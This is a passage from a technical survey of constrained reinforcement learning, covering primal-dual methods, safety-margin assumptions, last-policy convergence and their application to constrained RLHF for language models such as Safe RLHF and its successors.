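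Ding and Lavaei study a milder kind of change, in which rewards, costs and transition probabilities drift by a total amount that the learner knows. Their primal-dual method can work without a known margin, but having one improves the rate at which the bounds grow with the number of episodes K, not only the constants. If the problem has a known margin δ in every episode, regret and signed violation both grow like K^(2/3)/δ in small environments. Without a margin, the learner must know how much the costs and transitions drift within each stretch of episodes. Regret then grows like K^(2/3) and violation like K^(5/6), or both can grow like K^(3/4). For a million episodes, ignoring other factors, K^(2/3) is 10,000, K^(3/4) is about 32,000 and K^(5/6) is 100,000.

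Strong duality can sometimes replace the Slater condition, and for linear constraints the existence of a safe policy is often enough to guarantee it. Strong duality is harder to prove for a single long run. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) considers environments where the agent can travel between all the states that matter in the long run, but a badly chosen policy may keep it in one part forever. In such environments, the occupancy measures of fixed policies don't always form a polytope. Cheung's rooms are an example, because no fixed policy can split its time between them without spending a share of it on travel.

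They show that fixed policies can achieve every corner and interior point of the polytope, and miss only some boundary points. With a linear cost, some corner is optimal for any given multiplier, so the missing points don't change the penalised problem. In the constrained problem, fixed policies can reach the best value or come arbitrarily close to it. Strong duality therefore holds if at least one policy meets the limit.

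The learning algorithm of Yu, Baek and Lee still assumes that a strictly safe policy exists with a known margin, although the policy itself can be unknown. The designer needs the margin to choose a cap for the multiplier, because duality guarantees only that the multiplier is finite. Over T steps, regret and signed violation grow like T^(2/3), improving on the earlier T^(3/4) for large state spaces with linear structure.

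### Curved constraints without a margin

These results without a margin are all for linear constraints. For nonlinear convex constraints, the main guarantee during training is still ConRL's 1/√k bound on average regret and constraint violation. This bound needs no Slater condition, because optimistic estimates keep the best feasible policy available to the learner even if that policy has no margin.

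But without a margin, a small violation can correspond to a larger departure from the allowed behaviour. Under the rule x² ≤ 0, a robot that goes fast a fraction 1/k^(1/4) of the time violates the constraint by only 1/√k. After 100 million episodes, ignoring constants, the violation would be 0.0001, but the robot could still be going fast on 1% of its steps. MOMA's regret bound accounts for this effect through its factor for target sets that nearly graze the achievable outcomes.

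Wolf and colleagues also allow curved constraints on the occupancy measure, provided they are smooth. They assume only that some policy meets the constraint, and they rely on strong duality instead of a margin. Their method maximises the entropy minus β[g]₊², where [g]₊ is the amount by which a policy exceeds the limit and β is a large constant. If the optimal multiplier ν* is finite, a policy that exceeds the limit can gain at most ν*[g]₊ in entropy over the best policy that meets it. For a policy that maximises the penalised objective exactly, the penalty can't be larger than this gain, so the violation is at most ν*/β.

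With the robot's usual objective and β = 100, the learned policy goes fast 1% of the time under the rule x ≤ 0. Under x² ≤ 0, which has no finite multiplier, it goes fast 16% of the time, because the penalty is 100x⁴, which is tiny for small x. Strong duality is a weaker assumption than the Slater condition, but for curved constraints it still excludes some problems that have a perfectly safe policy.

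Fatkhullin and colleagues need neither assumption for their basic methods, which also cover curved constraints. Their proximal method works through a series of easier problems. They use the original problem's convex form to prove that each easier problem has a strictly safe point, even if the original has none.

In their bounds for smooth functions, the proximal method needs on the order of 1/ε² evaluations to come within ε of both the best value and the limit, or 1/(δε) if there is a margin of δ. At ε = 0.01, a margin of 0.25 reduces the number of evaluations from 10,000 to 400, ignoring constants and logarithms. A margin of 0.001 gives 100,000, which is more than the 10,000 from the bound that ignores the margin. The Slater condition therefore speeds up this method only if the margin is larger than the error the designer will accept. A different method in the same paper needs on the order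 of ν/ε evaluations under strong duality, where ν is an upper bound on the optimal multiplier.

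## Can the last policy be trusted, also when it is a neural network?

When training ends, an engineer usually keeps just the last policy. But many guarantees for primal-dual methods cover only the average of all the policies the method has run, and the last one can be far from that average.

### Why the policies swing across the limit

A primal-dual method repeats two small updates. The first one improves the policy for the combined reward r − νc, where ν is the multiplier. In the version that Efroni and colleagues analysed, the learner multiplies the probability of each action by exp(ηQ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Here Q is the expected total of the combined reward from that action onwards, and η is the step size. The second update is

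ν ← ν + η × (expected cost − limit),

with a floor at zero and a cap.

Suppose the two-speed robot maximises x, its share of fast steps, subject to x ≤ 1/2. It starts at x = 1/2 with the multiplier ν = 0. Going fast is worthwhile as long as ν is below 1, so x rises. ν rises too, but x is about 0.9 by the time ν reaches 1. x then starts to fall, but ν keeps rising while x is over the limit, and is close to 2 when x returns to 1/2. The high multiplier pushes x down to about 0.1, ν falls back to zero, and the cycle starts again. With η = 0.01, one cycle takes about 1,400 episodes. The robot breaks the limit in half of them, and its mean excess over all episodes is 0.14, however long it trains.

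The average still converges because the multiplier accumulates the violations. As long as ν stays below its cap, the signed violations over K episodes sum to at most the change in ν divided by η. With η = 0.01 and ν never above about 2, the average violation after a million episodes is at most 2/(0.01 × 1,000,000) = 0.0002.

Müller and colleagues observed such cycles in simulation. They generated random environments with five states, five actions and five steps, in which high reward tended to go with breaking the constraint. The standard method kept violating the constraint throughout. A larger step size made the swings faster but not smaller. One would expect this from the robot, where a larger step size shortens the cycle but doesn't change its height.

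Curvature can damp the swings. With the robot's usual functions, f(x) = 2x − x² and g(x) = x² − 1/4, going fast becomes less attractive as x rises, even before the multiplier reacts. With small steps, x overshoots 1/2 once and then settles there. Persistent cycles are therefore mainly a problem when rewards and costs are additive, though they also occur in experiments with curved objectives.

### Averaging the weights of a network

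One could keep all the policies and draw one at random before each episode. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that storing every policy takes a lot of memory. For a network with a million weights of four bytes each, 10,000 policies take up 40 gigabytes. They also object that the constraint holds only on average over the draw, so the policy the agent runs may break it badly.

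Averaging the weights of the networks takes fewer resources, but it doesn't average their behaviour. Suppose a tiny network sets the log-odds of going fast to the product of two weights, u × v. The log-odds are 4 both when u = v = 2 and when u = v = −2, so the robot goes fast 98% of the time in either case. Averaging the two settings gives u = v = 0, which makes the robot go fast only half of the time.

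Normalising the mixture's occupancy measure would give a single policy, but this requires a table of all states and actions, which neural networks are used to avoid. A guarantee about the average is therefore of little use to someone who trains a neural network and needs one policy to deploy.

### Damping the swings

For linear constraints, several methods now come with guarantees for individual policies. The first Lagrangian method of this kind for an unknown environment, OptAug-CMDP, appeared in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. It adds a quadratic term to the penalty, so that the policy responds to its own excess as well as to past violations. For the robot, each round maximises

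x − [ν + η(x − 1/2)]₊² / (2η).

With η = 4 and ν = 0, the best choice is x = 3/4. The multiplier then becomes 1, and in the next round the best choice is x = 1/2. With the ordinary penalty, every x would be equally good at ν = 1, so the penalty would not keep the robot at the limit.

Over K episodes, the regret and violation of OptAug-CMDP both grow like √K without cancellation. But because of the quadratic term, the problem in each round is no longer an ordinary MDP, so the algorithm has to solve a series of ordinary planning problems before every episode, as the entropy method of Hazan and colleagues does in each of its rounds. It also needs a known strictly safe policy and a lower bound on its margin, and runs that policy alone in a first phase. For the grid with 16 cells, 4 moves, 30 steps and a margin of 3, that phase lasts on the order of 100 million episodes, ignoring constants and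 logarithms.

Müller and colleagues then obtained a cancellation-free guarantee for a method whose updates need little computation. They add τ times the policy's entropy to the objective, which discourages extreme policies, and scale the multiplier by 1 − ητ before each update. Both changes damp the swings. For the robot with η = 0.01 and τ = 0.1, the swings shrink by a factor of about 2.7 every 1,000 episodes. But the robot settles at x = 0.596, because the regularised problem has a slightly different solution. With τ = 0.01 it settles at 0.51, and the swings take ten times as long to die down.

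This trade-off makes the proven rates slow. If the environment is known, the last policy comes within ε of the best value and of every limit after on the order of 1/ε¹⁰ updates. In an unknown environment, regret and violation without cancellation are at most of order K^0.93 over K episodes, so reducing the bound on average violation tenfold takes about 10¹⁴ times as many episodes. The proof assumes that a strictly safe policy exists, and the settings in the theorem depend on that policy's safety margin.

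The method did much better in the simulations, where its swings died down and its cancellation-free violation levelled off. But Müller and colleagues had to choose the settings by experiment, because the theorem's settings would have taken very many episodes to show a benefit. The standard method did better on the signed sums, which allow cancellation, so comparing only those sums would have favoured the less safe algorithm.

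### Adding a margin that shrinks

The regularised robot settles above its limit, and tightening the limit can correct that. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) combines regularisation and tightening in an algorithm called FlexDOME. In episode t, the strength of the regularisation and the margin by which the limit is tightened are both proportional to 1/t^(1/6), up to logarithmic factors.

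UC-CURL's margins only have to cover the errors in total, so a large margin in one period can pay for a large error in another. FlexDOME's margin has to cover the error in each episode separately. The violation in episode t is at most the positive part of

(distance from the regularised solution) + (bias from regularisation) − (margin).

The first two terms shrink at least as fast as 1/t^(1/6), up to logarithms, so a margin with a large enough constant eventually exceeds them. From then on, every policy is safe with high probability. Over T episodes, the total violation without cancellation therefore grows at most like a power of log T, while regret grows like T^(5/6). For a million episodes, T^(5/6) is 100,000, compared with about 370,000 for the bound of Müller and colleagues.

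FlexDOME doesn't need to know a safe policy, but its cap on the multiplier depends on the Slater constant, the margin by which a safe policy satisfies the constraints. The guarantee also takes effect only once FlexDOME's own safety margin has fallen below half this constant. Until then, the analysis allows the maximum violation in every episode, and the length of this period contains the factor H⁹, which is about 20 trillion for 30-step episodes.

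In their tests, Zuo, Wang and He scaled the margin down by a factor of 100,000 to avoid excessive caution. FlexDOME then kept its violation close to zero in random environments with 20 states, while the violation of two other primal-dual methods kept growing. In the version with fixed limits, FlexDOME had slightly more regret than the better of those two methods. Without the regularisation, large swings returned. The tests are good evidence for combining damping with a margin, but they provide little evidence about the schedule in the theorem because the margin was so small.

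### Letting the policy catch up with the price

The robot swings because its policy lags behind the multiplier. Dual descent removes the lag by computing the best policy for the current multiplier before each change of price. With an entropy term of strength τ, this policy is unique. The robot's is

x = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1 − ν)/τ)).

For τ = 0.1, x is 0.73 at ν = 0.9 and 0.27 at ν = 1.1. When ν is below 1, the robot immediately goes over the limit and ν rises; when ν is above 1, it falls. With small enough steps, ν goes straight to 1 and x to 1/2. Without the entropy term, x would jump from 1 to 0 as ν passed 1.

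However, every change of the multiplier requires solving a complete planning problem. Lu and colleagues prove that a single policy update is enough if the multiplier moves slowly, because the best policy then changes so little that the current policy stays close to it. At the end, the algorithm computes the policy for the final multiplier with only a few more updates. The table compares rates for a known environment, ignoring constants and logarithms.

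| Method | Policy updates for accuracy ε | At ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Regularised primal-dual (Müller and colleagues) | 1/ε¹⁰ | 10 billion |
| One policy update per price change | 1/ε⁵ | 100,000 |
| The same, starting from a nearly optimal policy for the first price | 1/ε^3.5 | 3,200 |
| Full planning before each price change | 1/ε² | 100 |

The last three rows come from Lu and colleagues. With the better starting point and K policy updates per change of the Lagrange multiplier, the exponent is 2 + 3/2^K, so three updates reduce it to about 2.4.

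Most earlier results of this type assumed that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state, which excludes any task that always starts in the same state. Lu and colleagues drop this assumption, but they still assume that a strictly safe policy exists, and its safety margin determines the range of the multiplier. The rates in the table also assume that the algorithm can evaluate each policy exactly.

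FlexDOME has a similar result, in which the last policy violates no constraints and comes within order ε of the best reward after about 1/ε⁴ updates. This rate, too, seems to hold only for a known environment. By the paper's bound on estimation errors, a learner's error shrinks like 1/t^(1/6), so an accuracy of ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁶ episodes.

Lu and colleagues also extend their method to log-linear policies, in which a weighted sum of known features determines the probability of each action. The rate is again 1/ε^3.5 if the features can represent the relevant values with an error of at most order ε⁴, or about 0.0001 for ε = 0.1. The method is therefore usable in large environments if very good features are already known. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, because they have to learn their features.

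### Hidden convexity

With a concave objective and convex constraints, the problem is convex in the occupancy measure d. But training a neural network adjusts its weights θ, which determine a policy, which in turn determines d. The objective is generally not concave in θ, so small uphill steps might in principle end at a poor local optimum.

Under certain conditions they can't. Let d* be the best occupancy measure and suppose the current policy has measure d. By concavity, mixing in a small weight w of d* gives

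f((1 − w)d + wd*) ≥ f(d) + w × (f(d*) − f(d)).

If some small change in θ produces this mixture, that change closes at least a share w of the gap. The size of the change is proportional to w, and for a smooth objective the error from following the slope over that distance is proportional to w². For small enough w the gain exceeds the error, so there is always an uphill direction until the policy is optimal. Researchers call this property hidden convexity.

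The argument only works under certain conditions on the map from θ to d. *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Ying, Guo and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the map is invertible near every θ, that a small change in d never requires a very large change in θ, and that some θ produces each mixture with d* that the argument uses.

The two-speed robot shows how this can fail. Let θ be the log-odds of going fast. Near x = 1/2, raising x by 0.001 requires raising θ by 0.004, but at x = 0.001 it requires raising θ by about 0.7. For a robot that starts there, the gradient with respect to θ is almost zero, even though going fast more often would help a great deal. States that the agent never visits cause a similar problem, because changing the policy there has no effect on d.

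Wolf and colleagues verify the conditions for a table of log-odds with one entry per state and action. They fix one entry per state, bound the others, and assume every state has a positive starting probability. Such policies can come as close as desired to any policy, including one that never randomises.

Neural networks don't meet the conditions as stated. In a network with the common ReLU activation, you can multiply the weights and offset going into a hidden unit by any positive number, and divide the weights coming out of it by the same number, without changing any output. Infinitely many settings near any θ therefore give the same policy, so the map isn't invertible. This redundancy may be harmless, since the argument above seems to need only one nearby setting that produces the mixture. A network too small to produce the mixture is a more serious problem, because the uphill path may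 then end early.

### Using the slope as a reward

To follow the slope of f in θ, one doesn't need a new kind of reinforcement learning algorithm. The expected total of a fixed reward r is the sum of d × r over all state-action pairs. By the chain rule, the slope of f(d) with respect to θ is the same as the slope of that sum for the reward

r(s, a) = the slope of f with respect to d(s, a),

held fixed at its current value. Any standard policy-gradient method can then take the next step. The simplest, REINFORCE, runs the policy and makes an action more likely if high rewards followed it.

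Hazan and colleagues use such a temporary reward to find a complete new policy in each round. A gradient method takes one small step and then recomputes the reward, so it only has to store one policy.

Ying and colleagues build a primal-dual method, PDPG, on this idea. Each round moves θ in the direction that increases f − νg, then changes ν by a small multiple of g. After T rounds, the average shortfall in f and the signed average violation are both at most of order 1/T^(1/3). If f is strongly concave, meaning that its curvature never falls below some positive constant, the rate improves to 1/√T. For an accuracy of 0.01, the two rates correspond to a million and 10,000 rounds. Tightening the limit by an amount of the same order reduces the signed average violation to zero.

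These results assume that a strictly safe policy exists with a known margin, and they measure training in rounds with exact gradients rather than in episodes of experience. They also hold only on average over the rounds. Ying and colleagues explain that a change in the multiplier can undo the progress of the last step, so improvement isn't guaranteed in every round.

In their experiment, an agent had to cross a plane while staying close to a demonstrated route. The constraint limited the Euclidean distance between the two occupancy measures, which makes this one of the few tests with a curved constraint. The agent learned to take whichever of two good routes was closer to the demonstration. Its policy was a network with 64 neurons in each layer. With the agent's two coordinates as inputs, it has fewer than 5,000 weights, whereas a full policy for the 200-by-200 grid of positions and five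 actions needs 160,000 numbers. The theorem therefore does not cover this experiment, because it requires a network that can represent every policy.

### A fixed penalty instead of a moving price

Wolf and colleagues avoid the swings by removing the multiplier. Their method, PGP, maximises the entropy minus β[g]₊² for a fixed β. The slope of this penalty is 2β[g]₊ times the slope of g, so 2β[g]₊ acts as the weight on the constraint. Unlike a multiplier, which depends on all past violations, this weight depends only on the current one and drops to zero as soon as the policy is back within the limit.

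Each update has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes.
2. Estimate the occupancy measure from the states and actions in the batch.
3. Compute the temporary rewards for the entropy and the penalty at that estimate.
4. Use the same batch to estimate the slope in θ, and take a small step.

Using one batch for both estimates saves data but introduces a bias, because the same random errors affect both. Much of the proof shows that this bias stays small.

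The theorem guarantees that the last policy's expected entropy is within ε of the best value and that its expected excess over the limit is at most ε. This takes on the order of 1/ε⁶ simulated episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the environment. To keep the excess of order ε, β has to be of order 1/ε. The number of updates is proportional to β/ε, or 1/ε², and the batch size to β²/ε², or 1/ε⁴. At ε = 0.1, that means on the order of 100 updates with 10,000 episodes each.

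The theorem assumes smooth functions, strong duality and the conditions on the map from θ to d. Its guarantee holds on average over the randomness of training, so a single run may do worse. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the last policy exceeds the limit by more than 10ε is at most 10%.

### How stable were the final policies?

Wolf and colleagues tuned PDPG's settings, then compared it with PGP on two tasks where the goal was to maximise entropy. FrozenLake is a small grid world with a linear safety constraint, which their theory covers. In SafeCartpole, a cart has to swing up a pole while staying within two units of the centre. They saved the policy after every epoch and checked the policies from the end of training, in 10 runs of FrozenLake and 5 of SafeCartpole.

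| Share of late policies that | PGP | PDPG |
|---|---|---|
| exceed the limit by at most 0.1, FrozenLake | 97.2% | 65.3% |
| exceed the limit by at most 0.01, FrozenLake | 92.4% | 51.0% |
| exceed the limit by at most 0.1, SafeCartpole | 96.9% | 70.0% |
| exceed the limit by at most 0.01, SafeCartpole | 94.5% | 53.3% |
| keep the pole up for more than 60 steps, SafeCartpole | 86.1% | 41.6% |

The figures cover the last 1,000 epochs for FrozenLake and the last 500 for SafeCartpole. Stopping PDPG at a random point near the end would have given about a one-in-three chance of a policy that clearly breaks the limit, compared with about 3% for PGP. In FrozenLake, PDPG kept oscillating around the limit even though entropy is a curved objective, so curvature alone didn't damp the oscillation.

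The 10,000 saved policies for FrozenLake come from only 10 runs, and neighbouring policies in a run are very similar. In SafeCartpole, about 14% of PGP's late policies failed to keep the pole up, and most of these could come from one bad run out of five. The difference between the methods is large enough to be convincing, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

PGP was also easy to tune. In FrozenLake, raising β from 0.005 to 100 reduced the violation and left the final entropy almost unchanged. Training took about 10,000 epochs instead of 2,200. This increase is much smaller than in the theorem's worst case, where the number of updates grows in proportion to β once β is large. A designer who doesn't know the right β can therefore choose a high one, with longer training as the main drawback.

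SafeCartpole has continuous states and actions, so the theorem does not cover it. The theorem also does not cover a third task, in which an agent explores a plane while staying close to a reference policy. With infinitely many states, PGP cannot keep a table of visits, so it has to fit a model of the occupancy measure to the data. PGP succeeded in experiments on both tasks, but Wolf and colleagues leave the theory for later work.

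Even in small environments, the theorem doesn't guarantee that any of the earlier policies are safe. At ε = 0.1, the agent runs about a million episodes before it has the policy that the theorem describes, and any of those episodes may break the limit. When the limit keeps the entropy from going higher, the policies near the end also tend to exceed it slightly, because the penalty applies only above the limit. PGP is therefore a reasonable choice for training in a simulator and deploying the result, but for training on a real machine it offers less protection than the methods that start from a known safe policy.

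### Large environments without constraints

PGP's theorem also doesn't address exploration, because it assumes that every state has a positive starting probability, so the agent sees all states without exploring. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) drops this assumption for concave objectives without constraints.

In its basic setting, each state-action pair has a known feature vector φ(s, a) and each next state has a known feature vector ψ(s′). The transition probabilities are p(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀMψ(s′), where the matrix M is unknown. With ten features of each kind, M has only 100 entries to estimate, however many states there are. The learner estimates M and the current policy's occupancy measure, uses the slope of f as a reward, adds a bonus for uncertain transitions and takes a policy-gradient step.

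If the learner collects new episodes for every update, it needs about 1/ε⁴ of them. A second version reuses old episodes to estimate the current policy's occupancy measure and needs only about 1/ε², apart from an error that depends on how well the chosen class of policies can represent the updates. For ε = 0.01, ignoring other factors, that is 10,000 episodes instead of 100 million. The objective must be Lipschitz and smooth, and its slope at a state-action pair must depend only on the time spent at that pair and possibly a few others, so that the learner never has to list all the states.

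A designer can include a safety limit as a penalty in f, but the theorem then bounds only the combined value of objective and penalty. The bound is also for a policy drawn at random from all those the algorithm has run, so it doesn't show that the last one is good.

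## Which of the assumptions hold when language models are trained under constraints?

Chatbot developers face a constrained problem because they want a language model to answer as helpfully as possible while rarely producing anything harmful. Most train the model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, a second network learns from their choices to score responses, and the language model learns to produce responses with high scores. In the constrained version, one network scores helpfulness and another scores harm.

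### The problem for a single response

Let x be a prompt, y a complete response, and π(y | x) the probability that the language model gives that response. The learned scores are r(x, y) for helpfulness and c(x, y) for harm. Training starts from a reference model π_ref, which has already learned to follow instructions from examples. The usual problem is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ.

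The averages are over both prompts and responses. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses from π, and β > 0 is its weight. This penalty keeps the model close to the reference. Maximising an imperfect score without it tends to make the responses worse.

Each episode has one step, in which the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. The expected scores are linear in the probabilities π(y | x), and the divergence is convex in them, so the objective is concave and the constraint is linear.

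The problem also has an explicit solution. For a fixed multiplier ν, define

π_ν(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp((r − νc)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging shows that every policy π satisfies

E[r − νc] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β × E[log Z(x)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ν).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero for π = π_ν and negative otherwise, so π_ν is the best policy for that multiplier. The right ν minimises β × E[log Z(x)] + ντ, which is convex in ν with slope τ − E[c]. At the minimum, the expected cost equals the limit, unless the limit already holds at ν = 0.

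Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a refusal, a cautious answer and a detailed answer that is harmful. Let π_ref = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), r = (0, 1, 2), c = (0, 0, 1) and β = 1. Without a constraint, the three weights are 0.5, 0.3e and 0.2e², so the harmful answer has probability 0.53. The table shows what happens when we limit that probability.

| Limit on harmful answer | ν | Refusal | Cautious | Harmful | Expected reward | KL |
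|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 4.7 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.30 |

The ratio between the two harmless responses is the same in every row, because the multiplier affects only responses with a cost. Each tenfold cut in the harmful response's probability requires raising ν by about 2.3. No finite ν brings that probability to zero, since a limit of zero fails the Slater condition.

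Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, derive this solution for several constraints at once and use it to avoid primal-dual training. Z depends only on the reference model and the scores, so a developer can sample responses from the reference model, use their scores to find ν, and then train the language model once on r − νc. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text.

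Rare responses can dominate Z, and the sampling step is likely to miss them. With β = 0.1, a response that scores one point more than all the others has its odds multiplied by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the reference model gives that response once in 10,000 samples, the trained model will give it 69% of the time. Huang and colleagues illustrate their method with 128 responses per prompt, and a sample of that size would contain such a response only about 1% of the time.

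### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) is the standard starting point for this work. They describe it as the first combination of safe reinforcement learning with RLHF, although *BeaverTails* (2023) had already trained a language model with a cost model and an adaptive multiplier a few months earlier.

Dai and colleagues asked annotators to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to label a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They first require the cost c(x, y) to be at most 0 for every response to every prompt. They then limit only the expected cost, because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every possible response is safe. The algorithm alternates between improving the language model and adjusting the multiplier.

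Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. On their evaluation prompts, the share of responses that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the final model more helpful. Dai and colleagues also compared one round of the method with training that used a fixed weight on the cost, testing seven weights from 0.01 to 100. Training with the extreme weights sacrificed one goal to the other, and even the moderate weights did worse than the adaptive multiplier.

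The formula above implies that a fixed weight equal to ν* would be just as good as an adaptive one. The adaptive multiplier probably did better because it reached a suitable value and could change as training progressed, which the theory of exact solutions doesn't cover. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) nevertheless proposes a fixed penalty.

The 2.45% is an experimental result, and the constraint alone would have allowed far more harm. Dai and colleagues train the cost model so that 1/(1 + exp(−c)) roughly estimates the probability that a response is unsafe. Harmless responses therefore have negative costs, which offset the positive costs of harmful ones. If 80% of the responses have a cost of −2 and 20% have a cost of 8, the average is zero, even though the 20% are almost certainly harmful. The designer can require a lower average by changing a constant in the constraint, but negative costs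 would still offset positive ones.

### What later papers prove

Safe RLHF was published without a convergence theorem, and the last model from a primal-dual method can break the limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) reduces the oscillations with "optimistic" updates, meaning that each update is based on a prediction of the next one. The paper assumes a strictly safe policy, bounded scores, and a reference model that gives every response a probability of at least some p_min > 0. If the algorithm can set each response's probability directly, a bound on the distance between the last policy and the best one shrinks by a constant factor in every round. For neural networks, the paper proves only that the last policy ends up within some distance of the best one, and that distance depends on the errors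 of the updates and on p_min.

In an example with two responses, where the better-scoring one may have a probability of at most 0.3, the proposed method converges but the standard method does not. This result depends on the multiplier's step size, which is 0.6 in the example. If the standard method updates the policy and the multiplier simultaneously, small swings around the optimum die out whenever that step size is below about 0.24.

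The Alpaca-7B experiment has a similar limitation, because Li, Ju and Shroff deliberately chose large step sizes that make the standard method unstable. Their method then met the safety constraint with competitive reward, while the standard one ended with worse safety scores. This is evidence that prediction makes training more robust to badly chosen settings, but a well-tuned standard method might do as well. The version they tested also uses prediction only for the multiplier, and it updates the network with PPO, a common policy-gradient method, instead of the update in the theorem.

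Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, avoid training separate reward and cost models by building on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the explicit solution in reverse. Any language model π is the best policy for the scores β × log(π/π_ref), so one can train π directly until these scores agree with people's comparisons. Du and colleagues first train a model this way on comparisons of helpfulness. They then use that model and comparisons of harm to train a policy for r − νc, ask people whether its responses are safe, and adjust ν based on their answers.

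After K rounds, the loss of utility and the constraint violation are both at most of order 1/√K plus terms for errors in the estimated scores. These error terms shrink if the comparisons cover the relevant responses well. The guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from all K rounds, not to the policy from the last round.

In the experiments, the main version keeps ν fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4, so it doesn't test the updates the theorem covers. A second version adjusts ν using a cost model from Dai and colleagues. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods, both versions scored better on reward and cost than every other method tested. On the test prompts of Dai and colleagues, both did worse than the final Safe RLHF model. The scores came from reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues had trained, which may favour the Safe RLHF model.

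Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test after training. During training, they tighten the cost limit by adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the estimated cost. They then run the trained model on prompts set aside for the test and compute an upper confidence bound on its expected cost. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

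With 1,000 test prompts, a standard deviation of 5 and 95% confidence, the average cost must be at least 0.26 below the threshold. The chance of returning a model whose expected cost exceeds the threshold is then at most about 5%. This guarantee needs no assumption about how the training works, so it also covers neural networks, which the other theorems handle poorly. In tests on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, the method produced safe models with high probability, as judged by the learned cost. The guarantee does not cover the models that existed during training.

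### The learned cost can be wrong

All these guarantees concern a cost estimated from human judgements. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, annotators agreed on safety 66.53% of the time. The cost model trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified 85.83% of test responses as safe or unsafe.

Training makes such errors worse, because it shifts the language model towards whatever the cost model fails to detect. Suppose the harmful answer in the example has two wordings, each with a probability of 0.1 under the reference model, and the cost model detects only one. If the limit is 0.2, the measured cost meets it exactly, but the true probability of a harmful answer is 0.49. Even if we forbid the detected wording, the other still has a probability of 0.36.

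ConRL's agent observes real costs, but a language model in training receives scores from a fixed network. Collecting more responses doesn't correct the network's mistakes, because it repeats them every time. Only new human judgements can correct them. Dai and colleagues partly address this by collecting new human comparisons in each round, including for prompts that researchers designed to provoke harmful responses.

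The limit also needs a meaningful zero. From comparisons, we can learn only the differences in cost between responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the costs for one prompt doesn't change the comparisons. Dai and colleagues fix the zero with their safe and unsafe labels. Huang and colleagues instead require the trained model to be safer than the reference model by a given amount, which cancels the constant. Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model on comparisons alone but still test it against a fixed threshold, so what the threshold permits depends on where training happened to put the zero.

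### A model that refuses

The Slater condition is easier to satisfy. Du and colleagues justify it by pointing to a model that refuses to answer harmful questions. A program that refuses every request would also suffice and is easy to write. In the three-response example, always refusing meets the limit of 0.2 with a margin of 0.2.

The divergence penalty for refusing is large but finite. A policy that always refuses has a divergence of log(1/p), where p is the reference model's probability of refusing. Even if p is one in a million, this is only 13.8. In the example, always refusing gives a utility of −0.69, compared with 0.80 for the best policy, so the multiplier is at most 1.49/0.2, or about 7.5. Its true value is 1.5. Du and colleagues' theorem requires a known bound of this kind, but in practice they tune it by experiment.

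If the developer also limits unnecessary refusals, a model that refuses every request is no longer strictly safe. A strictly safe policy then has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and whether one exists is an empirical question. The same is true if withholding an answer can do harm, as in a medical emergency.

Refusal is a known safe policy for most requests, though, so a developer could in principle use the methods that keep every policy safe from the first episode. Chittepu and colleagues don't fall back on a known safe policy. They count "No Solution Found" as safe and leave the next step to the user, who may return to the base model. If that model were Alpaca-7B, about half of its responses to Dai and colleagues' evaluation prompts would be harmful.

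### Too many responses, but easy resets

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. This number is finite, as the theory requires, but so large that the bounds are useless. The bound of Du and colleagues contains the square root of the number of prompt-response pairs, and that square root is about 10²²⁵ even for a single prompt. In the theorem of Li, Ju and Shroff, p_min is at most 1/10⁴⁵⁰.

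Du and colleagues also analyse a version that collects new comparisons during training and adds bonuses for responses the data cover poorly. Its bound no longer depends on the coverage of the original data, but it still grows with the number of prompt-response pairs. The experiments succeed with far less data than the bound requires, presumably because a network treats similar responses alike, which the theorem doesn't describe.

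The assumption that episodes can be repeated fits language models much better. During training, a model can answer the same prompt any number of times without changing anything outside the computer. The transitions are also known, since each new token is added to the text. A harmful response in training does little damage unless an annotator has to read it, so a guarantee for the final model is usually enough, as it is for a robot that trains in a simulator.

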